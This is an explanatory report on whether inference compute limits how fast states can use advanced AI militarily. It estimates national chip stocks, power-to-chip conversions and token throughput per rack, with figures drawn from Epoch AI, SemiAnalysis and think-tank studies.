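# Inference compute as a limit on how fast states can exploit advanced AI militarily

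## What the question is and what running a model requires

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained AI model, rather than to train one. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use it when a model sorts intercepted messages, looks for flaws in an adversary's software, helps engineers with a design or drafts a plan. Each of these jobs occupies specialised chips while it runs. A state with a very capable model still has to find chips to run it on, and companies and research laboratories usually need the same chips for their own work.

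Suppose a model can do an intelligence analyst's work: it reads the day's reports, checks them against older ones and writes an assessment that a supervisor would accept. How much of this work a state can get from the model this year depends on the number of chips and who gets to use them. The equivalent of a few hundred analysts would relieve one overworked office. The equivalent of a few million would let the state examine material that it could never have hired enough people to read. The model and the date on which it first became good enough are the same in both cases.

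### What happens when a model runs

A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, its weights. Developers set the weights during training by running enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions. Inference means running the trained model. A user supplies text, and chips combine it with the weights to produce an answer. Models process text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and write their answers one token at a time.

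AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Several firms make them and their speeds differ widely, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Operators link chips into racks, cabinets that work as one machine, and fill data centers with racks. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) reproduces estimates by the research group Epoch AI for one large site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Georgia: about 437,000 H100e, 506 megawatts of power and nearly $14 billion in capital cost.

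Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the example of running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with about a trillion publicly downloadable weights, on one Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. At half a byte each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, which fits easily in the rack's 13,400 gigabytes of fast memory. Speed is the harder constraint. The chips have to read the weights from memory again for each new token, which takes a little under a millisecond at the rack's top rate of 576 terabytes per second. Serving a single user would leave most of the rack's capacity unused, but one reading can serve every request in progress, so operators process many requests at once. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, the rack's total output rises until about 870 users share it. Beyond that, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, and an extra user only slows the others down.

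The figure of about 870 users per rack assumes short requests, with 8,000 tokens going in and 1,000 coming out. An analyst working with many documents at once needs a longer context length, which is the amount of text a model can process at one time. At 25,000 tokens, a rack can usefully serve about 130 users.

A "copy" can therefore mean either the stored weights or a running instance of the model, which works through one stream of tasks. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, since 500 gigabytes fit on a portable drive. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) class trained models, along with data and algorithms, as goods that any number of people can share without using them up. Running copies are scarcer because they need chips, and nobody else can use a chip's computing power while one party's calculation occupies it. Sastry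 and colleagues estimate that a single running copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips. That is the minimum for running the model at all, but many users can then share the hardware. Once a rack holds the model, the 870 users in Epoch AI's example need about a twelfth of a chip each, and the 130 users with longer documents need more than half a chip each.

A state that steals the weights of a rival's best model gains the model's full capability but no additional chips to run it. Unlike files, data centers also have fixed locations that can be attacked. Clancy and Naugle recount that on March 1, 2026, Iran attacked two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, and regional outages followed.

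### Two claims about the pace of military gains

The capability date is the date on which a model can first do a given kind of work. The first of two competing claims is that military gains follow that date closely, and that the number of copies is a detail that procurement settles later. Fighter aircraft offer a precedent. Clancy and Naugle point out that an air force flying mostly fifth-generation jets would fare well against a larger force of second-generation jets. A few copies can also have a large effect when what they produce spreads by itself. Sastry and colleagues give the examples of a design for a new pathogen and a sophisticated computer virus, either of which could cause harm far out of proportion to the computing used to create it.

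Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, another model with freely available weights, used security patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser. The attacks cost about $1,000 each. At that price, no defence ministry would have to compete for chips.

The rival claim concerns allocation, the division of a limited stock of compute among military, commercial and research uses. On this view, when a model first becomes good enough for some kind of work, few useful copies are available and many buyers compete for them. A military then gains only as fast as it can secure a share, so two states that have the same model on the same day may see similar benefits years apart.

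This claim builds on work by Sastry and colleagues, who wrote about using compute to govern AI rather than about war. They observed that wider deployment takes more compute and will probably have more impact, for good or ill. They cautioned that impact is not proportional to compute, because some uses of a model matter far more than others, and that a model with public weights can spread among many small owners without any single large data center.

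Clancy and Naugle, who work at the University of Maryland and at Sandia National Laboratories, applied this idea to national power. They compare training a model to designing and prototyping an aircraft, and running it to flying that aircraft in daily operations. An air force gains little from an excellent prototype if it flies no missions. Similarly, in their account, training makes a capability possible, but only inference delivers it.

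The comparison with fighter aircraft is useful but imperfect. A fighter belongs to the air force even when it sits in a hangar, whereas a chip used to answer shoppers' questions in the morning could in principle be used to analyse intercepted communications in the afternoon, if its owner agrees and security rules allow it. The division of chips between civilian and military use is therefore more fluid and more open to dispute than the division of aircraft. Oil may be a closer comparison, since armies and civilians use the same supply. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, describes computation as a new form of logistics that moves information to decision-makers as fuel convoys moved oil to the front, and that depends on supply chains just as slow and exposed.

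David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general of the US Air Force and dean of the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, wrote in the *Washington Post* in May 2026 that "a shortfall in data storage and computing capacity could be catastrophic" (quoted in Ma 2026, *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*). He was writing about storing military data and training AI on it as well as inference, and he was defending data centers at a time when many Americans were resisting their construction. The passages Ma quotes contain no estimate of the shortfall, but US intelligence agencies did run short of chips for classified work in 2026, so the concern is not purely hypothetical.

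Clancy and Naugle propose measuring a nation's AI power by its total computing rate for running models and by three counts of its frontier models, meaning models among the most capable of their time: those in the newest generation, those in the last three generations, and those in all generations. The computing rate fits the allocation claim, and the counts fit the capability-date claim. Clancy and Naugle do not choose between the claims. They call the measure notional, and they do not say how many extra chips would make up for lacking a newer model, which is what the claims disagree about.

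Whether the date a capability arrives or the compute allocated to it matters more probably depends on the task. The date is likely to matter more for finding a flaw in a piece of software, because someone has to find it only once and a single success may justify the whole effort. New intercepts keep arriving, and twice as many copies of a model can read roughly twice as much, so allocation is likely to matter more there.

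The allocation claim also has to account for how many agents could soon be running. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the compute produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, which is more than the number of analysts any army employs. If copies are still scarce for military purposes, the reason must be that the military's share is small, that each task uses very many tokens, or that a new model costs far more to run in its first months than later.

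### The chain of estimation

These possibilities can be put into one line of arithmetic:

**tasks done = chips reachable × tokens per chip × share allocated ÷ tokens per task**

The first two terms give the total text, measured in tokens, that a state's hardware could produce in a day. The share allocated is the fraction of that output used for military and intelligence work. Dividing by the tokens that an average task consumes gives the number of tasks completed per day. Li and Bye make a similar estimate for the whole world. They convert projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, into a number of chips and then into a number of agents. An estimate for a single state's military also needs the term for its share.

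The number of tasks a military can complete with a model depends partly on its share of the computing capacity and the number of tokens each task takes. In an invented example, a state has access to 100,000 chips that each generate 1,000 tokens a second, for a total of 8.64 trillion tokens a day. If the military gets 5 percent of that output and each task takes a million tokens, it can complete 432,000 tasks a day. If its share is 1 percent and each task takes ten million tokens, the same model on the same chips completes 8,640 tasks a day, a fiftieth as many.

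The result is the product of four terms, so their errors multiply. If each term is typically wrong by a factor of three and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result is typically wrong by a factor of about nine. If all four errors are in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 81. It therefore matters which terms are based on measurement.

The number of chips is the best-documented quantity. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The underlying dataset covers chips bought from five manufacturers since 2022, though it misses some owners. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of global compute since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A chip located in a country may still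 not be reachable, because it could be committed to a company's customers for years or sit in a building where nobody is allowed to handle secret material.

Researchers can also measure tokens per chip for a known model under known conditions. Epoch AI checked its calculation against 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, the predecessor of the model in its example, and found that real systems reached about 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and about 30 percent of their rated memory speed. Output depends heavily on the conditions, however. The same chips produce 40 times as many output tokens on requests with 8,000 tokens of input as on requests with 128,000. The developers of the leading closed models disclose little about how those models are designed, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation for them with much confidence.

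Nor does this term stand still. In November 2026 Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that raw compute had grown only 2.6-fold over the same period, so a bare count of H100e would have missed a good part of the increase. And chips sit idle some of the time. Clancy and Naugle assume that inference hardware runs at 40 percent of capacity and then delivers a tenth of its theoretical speed, which together would leave 4 percent. (Their own worked example arrives at 40 percent, apparently through a slip.)

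The share allocated is much closer to a guess. Even the division between training and inference is uncertain. Clancy and Naugle put training at nearly 70 percent of recent AI data center capacity. Sastry and colleagues cite older company figures that put inference at 60 percent of machine-learning energy use at Google and 90 percent of the workload at Amazon's cloud business. The older figures include services such as web search and voice recognition, which may explain part of the gap. Within a company, training and inference compete directly for compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute in 2025 at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, which the company divided between research and serving around a billion users. Records of who bought the chips do not show how much of the work on them is military.

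The number of tokens per task is the other uncertain input, and the best evidence on it comes from technology companies. Epoch AI calculates from a month of reported usage that Meta's 85,000 employees averaged about a million output tokens each per working day. Some engineers at Apple are reportedly allowed to spend up to $300 a day, which would buy about five million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are a workforce average and a spending limit for heavy users, not measurements of tokens per finished task, and an intelligence assessment could take far more or far less. The number also depends partly on policy, because an agency that has several copies of a model check every conclusion will use several times as many tokens as one that accepts the first draft.

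## Counting the AI chips a state can reach

A handful of companies sell nearly all AI chips, and the biggest publish their revenue, so outsiders can estimate the world's stock fairly well. It is harder to estimate how much of that stock one government could use, because some chips are not yet installed, some are in other countries, and almost all belong to companies with their own customers.

### The world total and the American share

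Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its revenue from AI hardware every quarter but seldom says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI uses the company's remarks to investors to split that revenue among chip models, then divides by estimated prices. For 2024, it assumes $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or the similar H200. Google designs its own chips and doesn't publish the numbers, so Epoch AI estimates them from the revenue of Broadcom, Google's partner in producing the chips. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts.

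Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide one check on the method. Huang said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so Huang's figures imply roughly 8 percent more computing power than the model does, a small difference for estimates of this kind.

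Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips to H100e by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, which is 1,979 trillion a second. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e. The conversion doesn't account for memory speed.

By this measure, sellers had delivered about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, because data centers need time to install chips. If the delay was one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running, and if it was two quarters, about 12 million. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, needed about three months to install them in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. This suggests the higher figure is closer, although chips can also spend time with a server assembler before they reach a data center.

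These totals are already out of date. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing power added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that pace held through 2026, cumulative sales passed 40 million H100e around the end of September and will exceed 50 million by the end of December. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's chips alone in one quarter of 2026. If installation takes a quarter, around 40 million H100e should be running at the turn of the year. This figure is an extrapolation, and a lull between chip generations could make it wrong by several million.

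Epoch AI combines customs records with estimates of domestic production to arrive at the American share mentioned earlier, 72 percent of compute since 2022. *The Compute Coalition* (2026), written by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, cites a similar result from a count of large computing clusters, with almost three quarters of the world's advanced clusters in the United States in May 2025. Applying 72 percent to the operating stock gives 9 to 12 million H100e in the United States at the end of 2025, and perhaps 25 to 30 million a year later.

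The estimates differ more for smaller holders. China's share is just over 5 percent by ownership, about 10 percent by customs records and 14 percent by the count of clusters. The ownership estimate is lower partly because it excludes smuggled chips. Customs records are also incomplete. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Counts of clusters miss whatever operators don't disclose, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in its charts as lower bounds. Regulators also want better information, and CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses proposals for verifying a chip's location after its sale.

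### From gigawatts to chips

Sales figures cannot show what stands at a particular site. For that, analysts use satellite images, building and air-quality permits, and company announcements, which often reveal how much electricity a data center can draw. Power then has to become chips:

**H100e = site power ÷ building overhead ÷ power per chip × H100e per chip**

Building overhead is the ratio of a site's total consumption to that of its computing equipment, and it covers cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows for values between 1.1 and 1.7. Power per chip includes the chip's share of the server and the network around it. An H100 needs about 1,453 watts in this sense, which works out at some 690 H100e for each megawatt of computing equipment. Other chips do better:

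| Chip | Power per chip, with server and network | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | about 690 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | about 750 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | about 1,210 |

OpenAI is the best test case because it has disclosed its power capacity, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips added each year match the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. That mix gives a little over 900 H100e per megawatt, and an estimated fleet of 1.74 million H100e (90 percent range 1.25 to 2.19 million). A separate estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services comes to 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving about 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

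The most common mistake is to confuse different measures of power. If OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts included cooling, which Epoch AI thinks unlikely, the estimate of its fleet would fall to just over 1 million H100e. World totals can mislead in the opposite way, by leaving out some of the power a data center uses. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the power needs of that stock at over 10 gigawatts, or about 1,500 H100e per megawatt, well above even the GB200 in the table. The 10-gigawatt figure probably covers only the chips, and a whole data center draws roughly twice as much. Applying 1,500 H100e per megawatt to a site's grid connection would therefore give about twice the chips it has.

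The age of the chips matters nearly as much. A hall with 100 megawatts of computing equipment holds about 69,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) if the operator filled it with H100s and 121,000 if the operator waited for GB200s. A power connection also doesn't show whether the racks are full.

Where a site's chip count and power are both known, the two figures are consistent. Project Rainier, the campus Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. At 871 watts each, they would draw 610 megawatts. Epoch AI puts the campus at over 600 megawatts and 470,000 H100e.

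### Location, ownership, use and command

A country's AI chips can mean the chips on its soil, the chips its companies own, the chips its AI developers use, or the chips its government can direct. The United States has 72 percent of the world's compute by location and 71 percent by ownership, but the two figures cover different sets of chips. The ownership figure includes Microsoft's data centers in Europe, while the location figure includes foreign companies' data centers in Texas.

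In many countries, the role of domestic companies in the AI supply chain differs greatly from the role of work done on the country's territory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements and identifies which countries take part in each. It records nine positions for Swiss companies but only one for work done in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while work done in Vietnam accounts for four. The report warns that neither a company's headquarters nor a site's location is enough to establish government control. That warning also applies to chips, although the report counts positions across the whole supply chain rather than chips themselves.

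Use differs again. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much compute five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference together:

| Developer | H100e in use, median | 90 percent range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
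| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38 percent of the world's operating stock if the stock was 16 million H100e, and about half if it was 12 million. Epoch AI judges that the five probably used less than half.

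Much of the rest does work that few people would call advanced AI. Google, which owned about 5 million H100e, says that around half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Outside estimates for mid-2025 put about half of Meta's in the systems that choose advertisements and posts. In an emergency, a government could therefore run a copy of one of the best models on chips that had been ranking advertisements, without first taking chips from the laboratories that build such models. It would need the model's weights and engineers to set the model up.

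Chips can also pass from one user to another without being moved. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. SpaceXAI had been using Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100 equivalents. A defence ministry with the same money could in principle have made the same deal.

A government that wanted to use AI chips would need to know which company controls them. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on hardware that may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI probably cannot reassign those chips, so a government that wanted them would have to go to Microsoft.

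There is no dataset of chips whose use a government can direct. The number depends on contracts, emergency law and which buildings may handle secret material. For the United States, it could range from a very small fraction of the domestic stock in an ordinary year to most of it in a national emergency. This range is far wider than any of the measurement errors above, which gives some support to the view that allocation sets the pace of military use.

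### Data centers abroad

Companies put data centers where they can get power soonest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt site and found that a year's delay costs about $550 million in the United States. That is more than 5 percent of the site's lifetime value, and more than the site would lose if electricity prices doubled. They estimate that a large project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build data centers in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia for the most advanced AI.

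In a crisis, the host state and the operator's home government could each shut the other out of such a site more easily than either could run it alone. The host controls the police, the courts and the power lines. The operator controls the passwords, the software updates and usually the model weights. Its home government can order it to stop serving a customer, but could not bring the chips home. A host that seized the building might struggle to operate the hardware, and the models, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues note, would fall behind without continued access to their provider.

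Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists theft of model weights and sabotage among the dangers, and adds that even a close ally's laws may compel a company to hand over data or change how it operates. The host also gains leverage over time, because moving a large site is expensive. The last danger is physical attack. When Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, the fire-suppression systems caused further damage with water. Iranian state media justified the attack on the Bahrain site by saying it supported American military and intelligence operations. If other enemies reason the same way, using a data center for military work makes it a target, which reduces the number of chips a state can count on in war.

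Reinforced walls, underground halls and air defences help, but Brookings doubts they can reliably stop sustained attacks by cheap drones. Insurers seem to have reached a similar conclusion. According to one estimate cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured.

Neither work opposes building data centers abroad. Brookings, in the opening paper of a longer project, asks which kinds of computing belong in which countries and does not yet estimate how likely each danger is. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to spread its data centers among democratic allies and avoid relying too heavily on the Gulf. Both discuss mainly the risk to American interests, but a host state might see the same facts as insurance.

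Some military work done on chips abroad could move home. Brookings points out that inference benefits from being near its users, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the delay from distance is unimportant for most uses today. A model that processes intercepts overnight, for example, can run on another continent. Whether the United States could bring such work back to its own territory at short notice again depends on allocation, because it would have to be willing to displace other users there.

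### States with few chips

Most states have no such reserve. The European Union had less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Europe's large, publicly reported AI data centers together have less computing power than the single campus in Indiana, and they found no major operating site in Australia, Italy or South Korea. These countries do have smaller clusters, which a count of large sites leaves out.

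Catching up is slow. The EU plans up to five "Gigafactories" with around 100,000 AI chips each. By June 2025 it had received 76 expressions of interest, but a year later nobody had started building any of them. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas received its first chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 GB200s by December.

Cheap electricity does not make it easy for poorer countries to enter the computing market. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) modelled trade in computing across 85 countries and found that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent, because hardware makes up most of the cost and has a world price. Buyers care more about stable rules, secure data and political alignment, and small doubts about these cancel the advantage of cheap power.

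These states can rent chips. One-year rentals of an H100 cost a little over $2 an hour in 2024, and prices for AI chips rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. Renting 10,000 H100e for a year at an assumed $2.50 an hour each would cost about $220 million, which many defence ministries could afford. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that a foreign provider might slow or cut off access in a crisis, when the customer needs it most, and that states cannot stockpile AI services as they do fuel or shells. Even an ally that has plenty of chips and keeps its promises may give its own forces priority.

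### Choosing the right stock

Which count to use depends on the situation that an analyst has in mind.

1. Start with chips in operation, not chips sold. For the United States at the end of 2025 this means 9 to 12 million H100e on its territory, where sales alone would suggest about 14 million.
2. For peacetime, set the national stock aside and ask what the ministry can buy or rent. A billion dollars a year, at $2.50 an hour, pays for about 46,000 H100e, or roughly half a percent of the American operating stock at that date. Secrecy rules may cut this further.
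3. For mobilisation, take all operating chips on the state's own territory, including those that rank advertisements or serve foreign customers. This is a ceiling. Subtract what the law does not let the government claim and what the civilian economy cannot do without.
4. For war, also subtract sites that the enemy can hit or cut off from power. Leave out data centers abroad unless the host is an ally that would defend them and keep them running.
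5. For a state that rents, count in war only the chips at home and those that an ally has firmly committed. Then check that the state holds model weights it can run without the provider's help, because chips without a model add nothing.

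## How many tokens those chips can produce

The same rack of chips can produce about 400,000 tokens a second or about 10,000, depending on how much text the model must read before each answer. Estimating a state's token output therefore requires an assumption about the work as well as a count of the hardware. Epoch AI's May 2026 calculation for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, shows where the difference comes from.

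### Reading the input and writing the answer

A model handles a request in two stages. In prefill, it reads the whole input in one pass. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. As it reads, it stores a set of numbers for each token in the KV cache, so that it can refer back to the token without processing it again. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this cache to a private notebook that gains one entry per token. The model rereads the whole cache before it writes each new token.

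Both stages need arithmetic, and both need data to move from the chips' memory to their processors. Chips can do the two at once, so Epoch AI counts only the slower one:

**time = the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)**

The arithmetic has two parts. For each token, every weight in use takes one multiplication and one addition. Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights for any one token, which makes 64 billion operations. The other part is attention, the step in which the model relates a token to all the earlier ones in view. Its cost grows with the context length:

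**operations per token = 2 × weights in use + 2 × (d_k + d_v) × heads × layers × context length**

Layers are the model's successive processing steps, and heads are the parallel units in each layer that compare tokens. The terms d_k and d_v are the lengths of the lists of numbers each head works with.

In decode, the memory has to supply the weights and every user's cache again at each step, and a step yields one token per request:

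**bytes read per step = weights + number of requests × cache per request**

For Kimi K2.6 this means 500 gigabytes for the weights and about 0.28 gigabytes for each request with 8,000 tokens of input.

Reading and decode have different bottlenecks. Reading 8,000 tokens takes 512 trillion operations for the weights, which a GB200 rack completes in 0.7 milliseconds at its rated speed of 720 quadrillion operations a second. Attention brings the total to about 1 millisecond per request. The rack fetches the weights once per pass, in 0.9 milliseconds, however many requests it is reading, so arithmetic is the limit once a few requests share the pass. In decode, the rack fetches the weights repeatedly, so memory bandwidth is the limit and the processors spend much of their time waiting for data.

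### What one rack can do

Operators have three main ways to put the waiting processors to work, and Epoch AI includes all of them.

Batching lets many requests share each fetch of the weights. Writing 1,000 tokens for every user takes 1,000 fetches, or about 868 milliseconds, plus half a millisecond per user to read that user's cache. The rack would write about 109,000 tokens a second in total with 100 users, and about 375,000 with 400.

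The rack can also overlap the two stages. While it writes answers for one batch, it uses its spare arithmetic capacity to start reading the inputs of the next. A batch of B users then takes the longer of two times, 1.5 × B milliseconds for arithmetic and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds for moving data. These are equal at 869 users, hence the earlier figure of about 870 users per rack. At that batch size, the rack writes 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or 667,000 a second. Without the overlap, the same batch would take two thirds longer.

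The third method is speculative decoding. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass and keeps those that match its own predictions. Each correct prediction saves a fetch of the large model's weights. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed of the writing stage for a batch of a given size. It doesn't speed up reading, so the gain over a whole request is 1.6-fold to 2-fold, and that gain disappears once arithmetic becomes the limit.

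A more detailed treatment of attention, which overlaps less neatly than the rest of the computation, gives the rack a theoretical output of about 610,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI then corrects for the gap it measured in test runs between rated and real speeds, and adds a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token, which lowers the estimate to about 400,000 output tokens a second.

Even that looks high compared with direct measurements. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, runs public tests of AI hardware. In April 2026 its best result for Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's design, was 12,587 tokens a second per GB200 chip, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5*. That number counts both input and output tokens. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, so output was only about 1,400 tokens a second per chip, or 100,000 per rack.

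The test didn't use speculative decoding, which could perhaps have raised the result to between 160,000 and 200,000. Epoch AI also notes that the best test runs used systems much smaller than a full rack, and that before correction, its model overestimated the measured results fivefold on average. It seems fair to treat 400,000 as what a well-tuned full rack could reach, and 100,000 as what engineers had demonstrated by that spring.

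The same tests show how much batching matters. With 4 requests in progress, each chip processed 231 tokens a second, and each user received 141. With 2,048 requests, each chip processed 54 times as many tokens, but each user received only 23 a second.

### The cost of long inputs

By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 48,000 racks' worth of Blackwell chips, 27,000 of the GB200 type and 21,000 of the newer GB300. Together they made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI applied its model to all of them for three lengths of input, each with 1,000 tokens of output:

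| Input per request | All Blackwell racks, output tokens per second | One rack, output tokens per second | 1,000 racks, output tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 400,000 | 35 trillion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | about 120,000 | about 10 trillion |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion | about 10,000 | about 0.9 trillion |

The last two columns reduce Epoch AI's figure for one rack in proportion to the fall in the world total. With short inputs, each rack produces 400,000 tokens per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 racks produce 1,000 × 400,000 × 86,400 = 34.6 trillion tokens a day. With the longest inputs, each rack produces 10,000 tokens per second, so 1,000 racks produce 1,000 × 10,000 × 86,400 = 0.86 trillion a day.

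A state could conceivably hold a thousand racks, though that would be a large number. They would contain 72,000 chips, equal to about 180,000 H100e, and draw about 150 megawatts before cooling. A billion dollars a year would rent about 250 of these racks, or 46,000 H100e.

The first and last rows have the same model, chips and answer length. The input is 16 times longer in the last row, but output falls 40-fold because of attention. The time for the weights' arithmetic grows in proportion to the input, from 0.7 milliseconds per request to about 11. The time for attention grows 256-fold, from roughly 0.3 milliseconds to about 75, because there are 16 times as many tokens and each must be compared with up to 16 times as many earlier ones. Reading the long input therefore takes over 80 times as long as reading the short one. Total output falls by less than that because Epoch AI's full model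 also includes the writing stage and the inefficiencies of real systems.

Long inputs also slow generation because each request needs its own cache in memory. A request with 128,000 tokens has a cache of about 4.5 gigabytes, so the caches of 110 such requests take up as much memory as the model's weights. With 8,000-token inputs, it takes about 1,800 requests to reach that point. Beyond it, most of the data read from memory serves only one request, so batching saves little. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that at long context the cache, more than the size of the model, determines how fast chips can generate text.

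Developers are working on models that read only part of the cache at each step. The method in *Coverage-Verified Sparse Attention* (2026) reads about 12 percent of it. If the cache makes up a fraction f of the data moved, the speedup is 1 ÷ (1 − f + 0.12 × f). This is 1.8-fold when the cache is half of the data moved, and it approaches 8.3-fold as that share nears 100 percent. The speedup applies to the writing stage, and only while memory is the bottleneck.

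### Where agents fall

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. After each step, the software adds the result to the conversation and sends all of it back to the model, so the input keeps growing.

*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a test that SemiAnalysis built from 393 recorded sessions of its staff using coding agents. The median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, or about 320 tokens read for each one written. The recordings cover a research firm's own use, but an agent that adds intercepted reports one after another to the same assessment would probably build up context in a similar way, which would place it near the bottom of the table.

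Some agents work with shorter inputs. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes another test built from coding sessions, in which the average input is about 27,000 tokens, close to the middle row. The sessions came from open models fixing problems in public code, and the testers cut them to fit the models' context limits, so the average may understate how long heavy users' inputs are.

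Epoch AI's bottom row also rests on the pessimistic assumption that every request is new. An agent's request mostly repeats the previous one, and a rack that has kept the cache can skip processing the repeated part. In the SemiAnalysis recordings, over 95 percent of the input is reusable, so caching removes most of the prefill arithmetic, which is the largest part of the computation for a long request.

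Operators then have to find room for the caches while agents wait for their tools, so they move some of them to slower, cheaper memory. In one test cited by Quilici and colleagues, reloading 32,000 tokens of context from that memory took 0.32 seconds, while recomputing them took about 2.5 seconds.

Measurements on the SemiAnalysis recordings suggest that the bottom row is nonetheless about right. vLLM (2026), an open-source project whose software many operators use to run models, tested two large open models on GB300 chips. Twelve chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, handled 256 agent sessions at once and processed 83,000 tokens a second per chip. Sixteen chips running Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, handled 48 sessions at once and processed 11,800 tokens a second per chip.

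Both rates count every input token, including those the chips looked up in a cache. Output is about 0.3 percent of all tokens in the median request. At that share, a full rack would write around 19,000 tokens a second with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2,600 with Kimi K3; the table's figure of 10,000 falls between the two. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because a minority of very long answers raises the average output, but they are still far below 400,000.

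Published throughput figures can therefore badly mislead a planner. For GB200 racks serving each user at 50 tokens a second, SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* gives 4,594 tokens a second per chip for short requests to that model, and its *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* gives 4,579 for agent sessions with the larger Kimi K3. The totals are almost identical, but output tokens make up about 510 of the first and perhaps 14 of the second.

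### Larger models and older chips

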